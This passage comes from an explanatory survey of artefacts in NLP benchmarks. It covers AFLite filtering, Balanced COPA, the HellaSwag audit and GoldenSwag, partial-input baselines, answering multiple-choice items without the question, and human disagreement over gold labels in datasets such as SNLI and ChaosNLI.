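It is debatable whether AFLite should have removed the problem about the monkey. A program could solve it by matching positive words, but a reader could solve it by common-sense inference, knowing that animals play with things that excite them. AFLite can't distinguish these two methods because it detects only that the answer is predictable.

Le Bras and colleagues measured the effect on SNLI, where they could compare people with models before and after filtering:

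| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| Humans | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Filtering left a much smaller training set, but RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size, so a lack of data explains little of its 30-point drop. The human score fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove some items that are simply easy. Items with wrong or disputed labels are also hard to predict, so they probably remain after filtering more often than clear ones. If so, unreliable labels cause part of the new difficulty.

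The best reply to this objection comes from tests on other datasets. Le Bras and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on all 550,000 SNLI pairs and another on 182,000 filtered ones, then tested both on HANS, a dataset of pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. On its three types of pair, the model trained on filtered data scored 94%, 46% and 39%, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% for the model trained on everything. The filtered-data model did slightly worse on some other tests. Training on the filtered items evidently made the model better at avoiding one known shortcut, which supports using AFLite to choose training data. These results do not show that the filtered items make a fairer test, and the lower human score is evidence against that.

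Filtering also damaged WinoGrande's design. The problems came in pairs with opposite answers, but AFLite could remove one problem and keep its twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining problems have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half. It adds that many of the remaining problems do not meet the Winograd Schema Challenge's criteria.

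### Giving every item a twin

Balancing keeps the easy items but makes their cues useless. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) applied balancing to COPA, the test of causes and effects on which Schwartz and colleagues' simple classifier had scored little better than chance. RoBERTa did better, choosing the right option 59.6% of the time without seeing the premise. One cue was the word "a", which appeared in only one of the two options in 21% of the training items. The option with "a" was correct in 57.5% of those items.

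For each of COPA's 500 training items, the researchers wrote a new premise that made the wrong option right:

| | Premise | Correct cause | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The stain came out of the shirt. | I bleached the shirt. | I patched the shirt. |
| Twin | The shirt did not have a hole anymore. | I patched the shirt. | I bleached the shirt. |

The result, Balanced COPA, relies on the same idea as Niven and Kao's reversed arguments, but they had used their reversed items for testing. Here the twins were for training, and the test was the original one. The researchers called a test item easy if RoBERTa had answered it correctly without the premise in all three runs:

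| Model | Training items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | original | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% |

With balanced training, both models lost their advantage on the easy items but improved on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that BERT had relied on the cues when they were available, and could learn the task to some degree without them. This result is more hopeful than Niven and Kao's. However, the balanced set was twice the size of the original, and when the researchers used only half of it, BERT scored 72.8% on the hard items, barely above its original score. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra examples.

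Balancing takes more work than filtering, because somebody has to think of each new premise. The twins can also be less natural. The majority vote of three workers was right on 100% of a sample of original items and 97% of the twins, and the workers agreed less often about the twins.

Even perfect balancing does not remove cues that depend on both the premise and the option. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) shuffled the words in COPA's options, and RoBERTa still averaged 78%. The paper treats this as a sign of such cues, for example words in the premise that tend to occur with words in the right option. But the shuffled words still convey much of an option's meaning. Someone who reads that a man broke his toe and then sees "hammer", "dropped" and "foot" in any order can still infer what happened.

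### The 2025 audit of HellaSwag

Filtering makes items hard for a model, and an item can be hard because it is badly written. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set, telling it which ending was supposed to be right:

| Fault | All items | From video captions | From WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical question | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
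| Another ending is just as good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No ending makes sense | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| The "right" ending is not the best | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

Claude also labelled at least one wrong ending as nonsensical in 84.5% of items. This is less surprising, since Zellers and colleagues wanted endings that people would find ridiculous, but it makes many items easy for a model that can detect nonsense. These labels come from one model, and the exact percentages would probably change with another judge.

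Chizhov and colleagues also gave ten models the endings without the question. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, which the researchers take as evidence that the question did not decide those answers. But the 68% includes items that a model answered correctly both times, so accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 92% with the question and 70% without it. The question clearly helped, but 70% is still far above the 25% expected by chance.

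Qwen chose the ending the benchmark marks as correct on 83% of the items where Claude labelled none of the endings sensible. It may have picked the least implausible ending, detected which one a person had written, or been trained on the answer.

The researchers then removed every item with a serious fault and released the rest as GoldenSwag:

| Reason for removal | Items removed |
|---|---|
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical question | 4,064 |
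| Ungrammatical wrong ending | 1,975 |
| At least seven of the ten models right without the question | 1,076 |
| More than one good ending | 583 |
| Endings of uneven length | 510 |
| Other faults | 309 |
| **Items left** | **1,525** |

The filtering kept only 15% of the items, and 98% of those came from WikiHow, so GoldenSwag barely tests models on the everyday scenes in the video captions. Without the question, the smaller models now scored below chance, partly because Chizhov and colleagues had removed items that the same models could answer without it. With the question, the smaller models did worse than on HellaSwag and the larger ones did better. GoldenSwag therefore separates weak models from strong ones more clearly, but leaves the strong ones even less room to improve.

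### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, or their answers, in a model's training data. Neither filtering nor balancing prevents it, because a model can memorise a filtered item or a pair of twins as easily as any other text. HellaSwag withheld its test set for this reason, but many people use the public validation set instead. WinoGrande's test answers are also secret, and researchers tend to report results on its 1,267 public validation items. The right endings to HellaSwag's WikiHow questions are also the actual text of public web pages, so a model may have been trained on the article without being trained on the benchmark.

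Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination is not the main reason models can answer without the question, because models often give the same wrong answer with and without it. That is convincing for a small model such as Pythia, which did so on 39% of items and gave the same right answer both times on 32%. For Qwen 2.5 32B the figures were 3% and 67%, which leaves contamination as a possible explanation. Using a program to generate new problems from rules for each test would avoid this difficulty.

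A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. HellaSwag is nearly saturated. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues estimated that human-level accuracy would take about a billion hours of training on a single graphics card, unless algorithms improved. Qwen's 92% is within four points of the human score, and OLMo 2 32B, an open model from 2025, scored 86%. If Claude's judgements are roughly right, some of the remaining errors are due to flaws in the benchmark. The scoring method can also change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. Qwen's score fell from 92% to 84% when the researchers compared the probabilities Qwen gave the endings instead of asking it to choose one.

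WinoGrande has lasted somewhat better. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), developers still often use it to evaluate new models. Their published scores include 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4, against 94% for people. A system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% on the public leaderboard by 2022. The validation set has only 1,267 items, so a score near 87% has a margin of error of almost two points either way, and small differences between strong models mean little.

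HellaSwag was one of the tests in the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which thousands of people used to choose models. It is still convenient for testing small models, because researchers can score it from the model's probabilities without relying on the model to follow instructions.

Zellers and colleagues expected HellaSwag to be solved eventually and proposed building a successor in the same format, using the best available models as generator and filter. Their method needs a generator that often writes nonsense and a filter that often fails to detect it. As language models get better at writing, more of their "wrong" endings will be sensible, and human checkers will have to discard more of them.

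## Does a high score on part of the question prove that a model ignores the rest?

A model can label about two-thirds of SNLI's test items correctly from the hypothesis alone. Many researchers therefore suspected that models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis were also relying on cues in the hypothesis, and had never learned to reason about the two sentences together. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute a version of this view to Poliak and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues, among others, and argue that it goes beyond the evidence.

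The partial-input baseline is a different model from the full-input model. It is trained without premises, so it can learn only the cues to the answer in the hypothesis. A model trained on whole items might learn those cues, the inference or a mixture of both. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to training a person, who has to rely on cues if given only half of each example but may still learn to do the task properly if given all of it.

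### Rewriting the context

To find out what full-input models had learned, Srikanth and Rudinger needed items in which the cue and the inference lead to different answers. They called the sentence with the cues the target (the hypothesis in SNLI and the update in δ-NLI) and everything else the context. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with and without the context. The full-input models scored 91% on SNLI and 82% on δ-SNLI, while the target-only models scored 70% and 65%.

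They also trained a bag-of-words model, which used only the words and short phrases in the whole item. From each dataset, they took 300 test items that either this model or the target-only RoBERTa had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. One researcher rewrote each item's context to change the correct label, but left the target unchanged. The other labelled the new items without knowing the intended answers. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

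Here is one edited item of each kind, with the premises shortened:

| | SNLI | δ-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Target (unchanged) | A little girl is riding her ox in a desert. | Blackout curtains cover the windows. |
| Old context | A girl walks an ox through a green field. | An audience listens to a concerto in the dark. The concert is being held at night. |
| New context | A girl sits on an ox that is crossing the Sahara. | An audience listens to a concerto in the dark. The concert is being held during the day. |
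| Correct label | contradiction, then entailment | weakener, then strengthener |

In the second item, the darkness suggests that it is night, but blackout curtains would also explain it. The curtains therefore make a night concert less likely and a daytime one more likely.

A model that used only the target would repeat its old answer and get most of the edited items wrong. The bag-of-words model did little better than that. It scored 16% on the SNLI items and 24.3% on the δ-SNLI items, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. The full-input RoBERTa, with no further training, did much better:

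| Dataset | Old label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment | neutral | 76% |
| SNLI | entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| SNLI | neutral | entailment | 42% |
| SNLI | neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| SNLI | contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| SNLI | contradiction | neutral | 78% |
| δ-SNLI | weakener | strengthener | 76% |
| δ-SNLI | strengthener | weakener | 75% |

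RoBERTa had evidently learned to use the context, and on most of these items the context outweighed the cues. The cues still had some influence. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the SNLI items, far below its usual 91%, though hand-edited sentences may also be harder. When a neutral item became an entailment, RoBERTa usually got it wrong, often by still answering "neutral". Srikanth and Rudinger don't explain this. Perhaps neutral hypotheses contain the added causes and purposes that Gururangan and colleagues had noticed, and RoBERTa treated these as a sign of the neutral label even when the new premise supported them. On a small group of δ-SNLI items, RoBERTa also stayed confident in the old label, which the researchers attribute to strong cues in the update.

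Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", because a high score shows that a full-input model might be ignoring the context but cannot prove that it is. Using the context is necessary for inference, and RoBERTa did use it, but they do not claim that using it is sufficient. For example, a model that labels a pair by counting the words its two sentences share also uses the premise but makes no inference.

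The δ-SNLI result comes from items in which the researchers rewrote only the hypothesis, so it shows that RoBERTa used the relation between the hypothesis and the update, but not that it used the premise. Earlier tests had found that RoBERTa could do almost as well without the premise.

Later researchers have adopted this reading of the baselines. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers move a cue but leave the agent's error where it was. Any change in the judging model's answer must then come from the cue.

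### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Editing 600 items by hand takes a lot of work, and Srikanth and Rudinger tested only one model on two related datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a simpler version and applied it to ten datasets. They take an item that a model has labelled as an entailment or a contradiction, and replace its premise with one from another item, chosen at random. For instance, "The other men shuffled" might become "The dog barked", while the hypothesis is still that the other men were shuffled around. The two sentences now have nothing to do with each other, so the model should switch to "neutral". The researchers repeat this with five random premises per item and calculate:

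attentiveness = swaps after which the model changes its answer / all swaps

They used equivalent swaps for other tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases or answering questions about a passage. These are the results for twelve fine-tuned models on four of the datasets, leaving out models that had failed to learn the task:

| Dataset | Task | Majority baseline | Best partial-input score | Attentiveness |
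|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | textual entailment | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97% to 100% |
| MNLI (MultiNLI) | natural language inference | 35.4% | 61.7% | 47% to 82% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 55.8% | 58.6% | 79% to 100% |
| SQuAD2.0 | questions about a passage | 33.4% | 98.5% | 98% to 99.5% |

The suspicion that models ignore the premise was partly right on MNLI, where the cues are strong and the models often kept their answer when the premise had become irrelevant. On SQuAD2.0, the partial-input score was even higher, but the full-input models nearly always detected the swap. That partial-input score is unusual because the researchers gave the model an unrelated passage with the correct answer inserted, and the answer may have stood out. Even without SQuAD2.0, the size of the partial-input score is a poor guide to whether a model ignores the rest of the input. Some models detected the swap less often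 on PAWS, which has hardly any such cues, than any model did on RTE. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on cues depends on the task and the data.

A low attentiveness score is more informative than a high one. Random sentences rarely have many words in common, so a model can score almost perfectly by checking for shared words, as the researchers acknowledge. As a remedy for low attentiveness, they added randomly paired sentences labelled "neutral" to the MNLI training data. The attentiveness of one model, T5-large, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model had learned to recognise unrelated pairs, but it may not have become any better at using a relevant premise.

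Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI, so their results don't directly contradict those of Srikanth and Rudinger. SNLI's captions describe such similar scenes that a random premise often still bears on the hypothesis, and only 70% of the swapped pairs that Elazar's team checked were neutral. Their method also skips every item that a model first labels neutral, and Srikanth and Rudinger found RoBERTa's worst failures among those items.

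Elazar and colleagues also tested models using only prompts. Without solved examples, GPT-3 scored 53.7% for accuracy and 92.9% for attentiveness on MNLI. With nine examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell to 62.0%. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI's labels, though that alone would not explain why it was so attentive without examples. The attentiveness of Flan-T5-XL, which was trained on many tasks with written instructions, stayed above 98% with and without examples.

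A third approach is to give a full-input model a premise that contains no useful information. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), a fine-tuned RoBERTa given such premises was 23.3 points more accurate on SNLI's easy hypotheses than on its hard ones, where it scored below chance. This is good evidence that RoBERTa had learned the cues and relies on them when the premise is uninformative. It is weaker evidence about ordinary items, because a model trained on informative premises may behave differently when it gets an uninformative one. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues rejected the similar idea of deleting the premise.

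### What a low partial-input score leaves open

A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a new dataset has no artefacts, though researchers often treat it as proof. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* shows why, using datasets designed to be trivially easy for a model that is given the whole item.

In one, the researchers copied every SNLI item three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis now appears once with each label, so a hypothesis-only model cannot beat chance, but a full-input model can read the answer off the premise. A premise-only model would expose this trick, so they hid the answer better in a second dataset. They added one code letter to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

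| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and column contains every label once, so neither letter alone helps predict the label. A model given both letters can get every item right without understanding English.

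The researchers then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. With that one extra word, the model solved 15% of the items that had seemed to need the premise (4.5 of 29.9 percentage points). In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the last noun of the premise is "camera". BERT answered "contradiction", apparently because similar training items had people smiling at cameras. The researchers call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a human reader. That is debatable here, since people usually smile for a camera, and a reader who knew only that one was present might reasonably doubt that the boy was crying.

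Some dataset makers still take a low score on part of the question to mean that their dataset is free of artefacts. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, two models scored between 21 and 29 without the premise, below the chance level of 33.3. The researchers conclude that the benchmark is robust against simple artefacts and requires reasoning about both sentences. But a model with no premise may sensibly answer "neutral" to nearly everything, which would produce a low score whether or not the hypotheses contain cues.

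*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) contains a similar argument, based on a hypothesis-only model trained on a different dataset. Such a model can detect only the cues that the two datasets share, so it will miss any that come from differences in their writers' habits. Sometimes the datasets do share many cues. Proebsting and Poliak found that a BERT model trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses could label 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, a higher share than on SNLI itself.

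### Multiple-choice items without the question

A prompted model can do better than chance from the answer options alone, even though it gets only a few solved examples. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four open models the answer options without the questions for HellaSwag, the school science test ARC, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompts included between 5 and 25 solved examples. The models clearly beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest lead was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B chose the right ending 58.5% of the time.

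The researchers tested three explanations, the first being that the models had memorised the answers. To check this, they gave each model the question with useless options, for example four blanks, and asked for the letter of the right one. With one slight exception, the models did no better than the baseline. This suggests that the models had not memorised the letters, but the test can't rule out that they had memorised the wording of the right answers, which would not have helped them choose a letter.

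The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted the right option and one other got half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested did better with one option at a time, possibly because its wrong endings were written by a machine.

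The third explanation was that the models could work out the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing an option directly, though the two methods often succeeded on different items. The researchers then examined 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 had answered correctly by writing its own question. In 43 of them, one of the options answered LLaMA-2's question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. When LLaMA-2 chose a wrong option, its question never matched the original.

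Working out a question from its possible answers is an inference to the best explanation, like deciding why Carl left the shop frustrated, and it may be harder than answering the question. It therefore makes little sense to dismiss every correct choice as a trick. But the benchmark was meant to test a different inference, and LLaMA-2 made most of its correct choices without recovering the question. The researchers conclude that artefacts could account for those choices.

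The models that Balepur and colleagues tested in 2025, which reason in writing, recovered the question more often. But reasoning improved accuracy when the question was withheld in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason made little difference.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used such reconstructions to count shortcuts more strictly. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if models chose the right option without seeing the question and failed to reconstruct it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of suspect items fell from 83% to 6%. The share was 31% for HellaSwag and 34% for GoldenSwag, its cleaned version.

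The stricter count may be too lenient. The same audit found that 47% of TruthfulQA's items appear online, so a model might reconstruct a question from memory. The item would then count as free of shortcuts even though the model made no inference.

### Do models need the cues when they have the question?

None of these experiments shows how a model chooses when it is also given the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. As with Niven and Kao's reversed arguments, a model that ignores the question gets exactly one of each pair right.

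They found such pairs by searching six existing datasets, most of them about common sense, for two questions where the right answer to each was a wrong option for the other. This produced 820 questions without anyone writing new ones. They then ranked 12 models by accuracy on the original datasets and on the paired questions. If a model ranked high on the original datasets because of the options alone, it should have ranked lower on the paired questions.

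No model fell far. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models change places:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, so only about three or four of the 66 pairs among the 12 models changed order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models did not owe their ranks mainly to cues in the options. This is good evidence about the models' order but weaker evidence about their scores, because the order would stay the same if all 12 relied on the cues to a similar degree. In the *BenchMarker* audit, removing the items with shortcuts left the ranking of ten newer models unchanged, but this result has the same limitation.

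### Cleaning a test against one model

Benchmark makers might want to remove these cues even if current models don't depend on them, but Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that this is difficult. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose among the options without the question. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, even though Chizhov and colleagues had excluded items from GoldenSwag that models could answer without the question when prompted, without fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, Qwen3-4B scored 23% with a prompt and 41% after fine-tuning. The higher score shows how much a model can learn to use patterns in the options. Chandak and colleagues accept that it doesn't show a model would use those patterns when it has the question.

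A stronger model can also find clues in the answer options that a weaker one missed. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed the items it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected by chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

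Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, but it answered "A" on 92% of items, and "A" was correct slightly more often than the other letters. To correct for such habits, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that chooses by position alone then averages exactly 25%, because its preferences for the four positions must add up to 100%. After this correction, GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 24 points above it, so favouring a particular letter does not explain their scores. Fourteen of the eighteen models tested were within about three points of chance.

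One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Someone who knew the civil code could recognise the genuine legal phrase without reading the question. GPT-5.6 may be doing the same, in which case its score reflects legal knowledge but not the ability to apply it to a question. Ovcharov found no such problem in another law benchmark, LEXam, where the options have the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question.

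Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and using answer matching, in which a model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, even a small checking model agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based marker, while multiple-choice scores agreed with it poorly. But the method needs questions with one correct answer, or at most a short list of them. It would not work for HellaSwag, where a scene such as a woman sitting down at a piano has many sensible continuations.

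## Do people agree on what common sense implies?

People may disagree about what a woman who sits down at a piano will probably do next. Benchmarks still record one gold label per item, often the majority vote of a few people, as in SNLI. Benchmark makers usually treat the outvoted labels as mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*.

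### More raters and more context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 premise-hypothesis pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 online workers. The workers used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was given the premise, from definitely false to definitely true. The researchers dropped workers whose ratings had little correlation with other workers' ratings, and rescaled the remaining ratings because some people use the ends of a slider more than others do. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

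The ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve if the pair has one true answer that people miss by varying amounts, and two clusters if people understand the pair in two different ways. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside, fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight, and the extra clusters tended to reappear in the ratings set aside. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

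Random slips can't explain such clusters, and collecting more ratings would make them clearer. However, ratings would also cluster if many people made the same mistake for the same reason, so the test doesn't show that both answers are reasonable.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagree because they are shown isolated sentences, which leave each reader to imagine a different situation, and found that disagreement grew with more context. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. They then collected ratings for the two words alone, for the two sentences, and for the hypothesis with the whole original paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for the words, 0.41 for the sentences, and 0.56 with the paragraph. In one example, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but split into two groups after reading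 a paragraph about boating on a particular canal.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people with little context fall back on the same default interpretation. They also concede that longer texts take more effort, which could make the ratings more scattered. Inattention should have less effect on their measure of separate clusters of ratings, which rose from words to sentences but hardly changed from sentences to paragraphs. So more context didn't reduce disagreement, but the evidence that it increased disagreement is weaker.

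### What a majority vote hides

Suppose a test item has the premise "A man in a suit is running along a station platform" and the hypothesis "He is late for a train", and that 55% of readers would call this an entailment and 45% would call it neutral. If all of them voted, the gold label would be "entailment", and a model that answered "neutral" would be marked wrong even though nearly half of readers agreed with it. If only five randomly chosen readers voted, the gold label would have a 41% chance of being "neutral".

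Now suppose that a test has 1,000 items. Readers all agree on 800 of them and split 55 to 45 on the other 200. These are the average scores of two models and a person who all get the 800 clear items right:

| | Gold labels from all readers | Gold labels from five readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model giving the more popular answer to split items | 100% | 91.9% |
| Model giving the less popular answer to split items | 80% | 88.1% |
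| One person giving their own opinion | 91% | 90.2% |

When the gold labels come from all readers, the first model beats the person by nine points, but only because it better predicts how readers vote. This effect can produce misleading reports of superhuman performance, according to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). A model can learn from the training set which answers people usually give, while the people it is compared with report their own judgement.

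With only five voters, the gap between the two models shrinks from 20 points to about 4. A model that always gave the answer most readers favor would have an expected score of at most 92%. To do better on average, it would need information about how those five people voted, or access to the answers.

### Labels as probabilities

One way to preserve more of what people think is to replace the three labels with a number. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, had workers estimate the probability of the hypothesis for 61,597 SNLI pairs. Their slider allowed very fine distinctions near 0% and 100%, because people are especially sensitive to differences there. Two or three people rated each pair, and their average became the gold label. These five hypotheses all have the premise that a man is singing into a microphone, and SNLI labels all of them neutral:

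| Hypothesis | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

The numbers distinguish between pairs that share the neutral label. They also require a model to estimate how strong an inference is. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the average ratings. On the development items, its predictions correlated with those averages at 0.64, or 0.68 with additional training on SNLI's ordinary labels. The averages of three new ratings per pair correlated with the original averages at 0.70.

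BERT was thus close to the human figure, but it made errors that few people would make. Given that a race car sits in the pits, it assigned a 72% probability to the car going fast, while the human average was almost zero. The human figure is also a low benchmark, because both sets of averages come from so few people.

An average can hide disagreement, as a majority vote can. In one pair, a wrestler in red cries while one in blue celebrates, and raters gave the hypothesis that the wrestler in blue is undefeated an average probability of 50%. Every rater may have thought the chances were even, or one may have been nearly certain that it was true and another that it was false. Chen and colleagues say they were concerned with the uncertainty of the inference, whereas Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted models to predict the whole range of human judgements.

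### Labels as distributions

Researchers need many labels per item to record that range. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two-thirds of the items were SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, chosen because only three of their original five labels had agreed. The rest were the full development set of ART, the test of explanations that includes Carl and his tortillas.

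They took care to exclude careless workers. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MultiNLI items failed a short test on pairs with an obvious answer. One in ten of the later items was also a hidden check of this kind, and the researchers blocked anyone who got too many wrong. Two of the SNLI pairs show what the extra labels revealed:

| Premise | Hypothesis | First five labels | 100 new labels |
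|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | She is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person with a huge parachute is gliding at sunrise. | The person is falling to safety. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the chosen SNLI items, 32% of the MultiNLI items and 11% of the ART items. The researchers had picked the most disputed pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, so these changes affect only about 4% of the full SNLI development set and about 5% of the MultiNLI one.

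To estimate human accuracy, Nie and colleagues asked another 100 people to label 200 items from each source. The choice of gold label made a large difference to the comparison with models:

| Source | RoBERTa-large, old labels | Humans, old labels | RoBERTa-large, new labels | Humans, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 74.9% | 77.5% | 78.7% | 94% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 66% | 63.5% | 86% |
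| ART | 85.3% | 88.5% | 83.7% | 97% |

On the disputed MultiNLI items, RoBERTa appeared to match people when scored against the old labels, but was more than 22 points behind them on the new ones. The human scores are for a crowd, though, and one person giving their own opinion would probably agree with the majority less often.

Across all the models tested, accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Most of the models' remaining errors were therefore on questions that also divided people, and Nie and colleagues doubt that improving scores on those questions is worthwhile. They would rather compare a model's probabilities for the labels, q, with the shares of people who chose them, p. Their main measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

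JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where m = ½(p + q) and KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The distance is zero if p and q are identical. Between two separate groups of 100 people, it was about 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MultiNLI. The best models were 0.22 and 0.31 from the human distribution. For MultiNLI, giving every label the same probability did slightly better, at 0.30. More accurate models weren't consistently closer to the human distribution, so predicting the majority label and predicting the spread of opinion seem to be different skills. Researchers still use ChaosNLI to test how well models predict the spread, for example in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

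### Rating answer options one at a time

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem because several options may be plausible. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) examined 125 questions from each of two popular tests, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Social IQa describes a social situation and offers three answers to a question about someone in it. CommonsenseQA asks about general knowledge and offers five answers.

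The researchers reasoned that the right answer should be the most plausible one, and that an option's plausibility shouldn't depend on the other options. Raters therefore saw a question with only one option and rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each option received five ratings, and nobody rated two options for the same question. In both tests, the option with the highest average rating was not the gold answer for 22.4% of the questions.

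One of these questions is about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves:

| Option | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average, but it isn't the gold answer. All three feelings make sense, and the question gives no reason to expect only one. If just one rater had given "relieved" a 5 instead of a 2, it would have tied with "proud". Agreement on the Social IQa ratings was low, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.46, compared with 0.64 for CommonsenseQA and 0.62 to 0.69 for the parts of δ-NLI.

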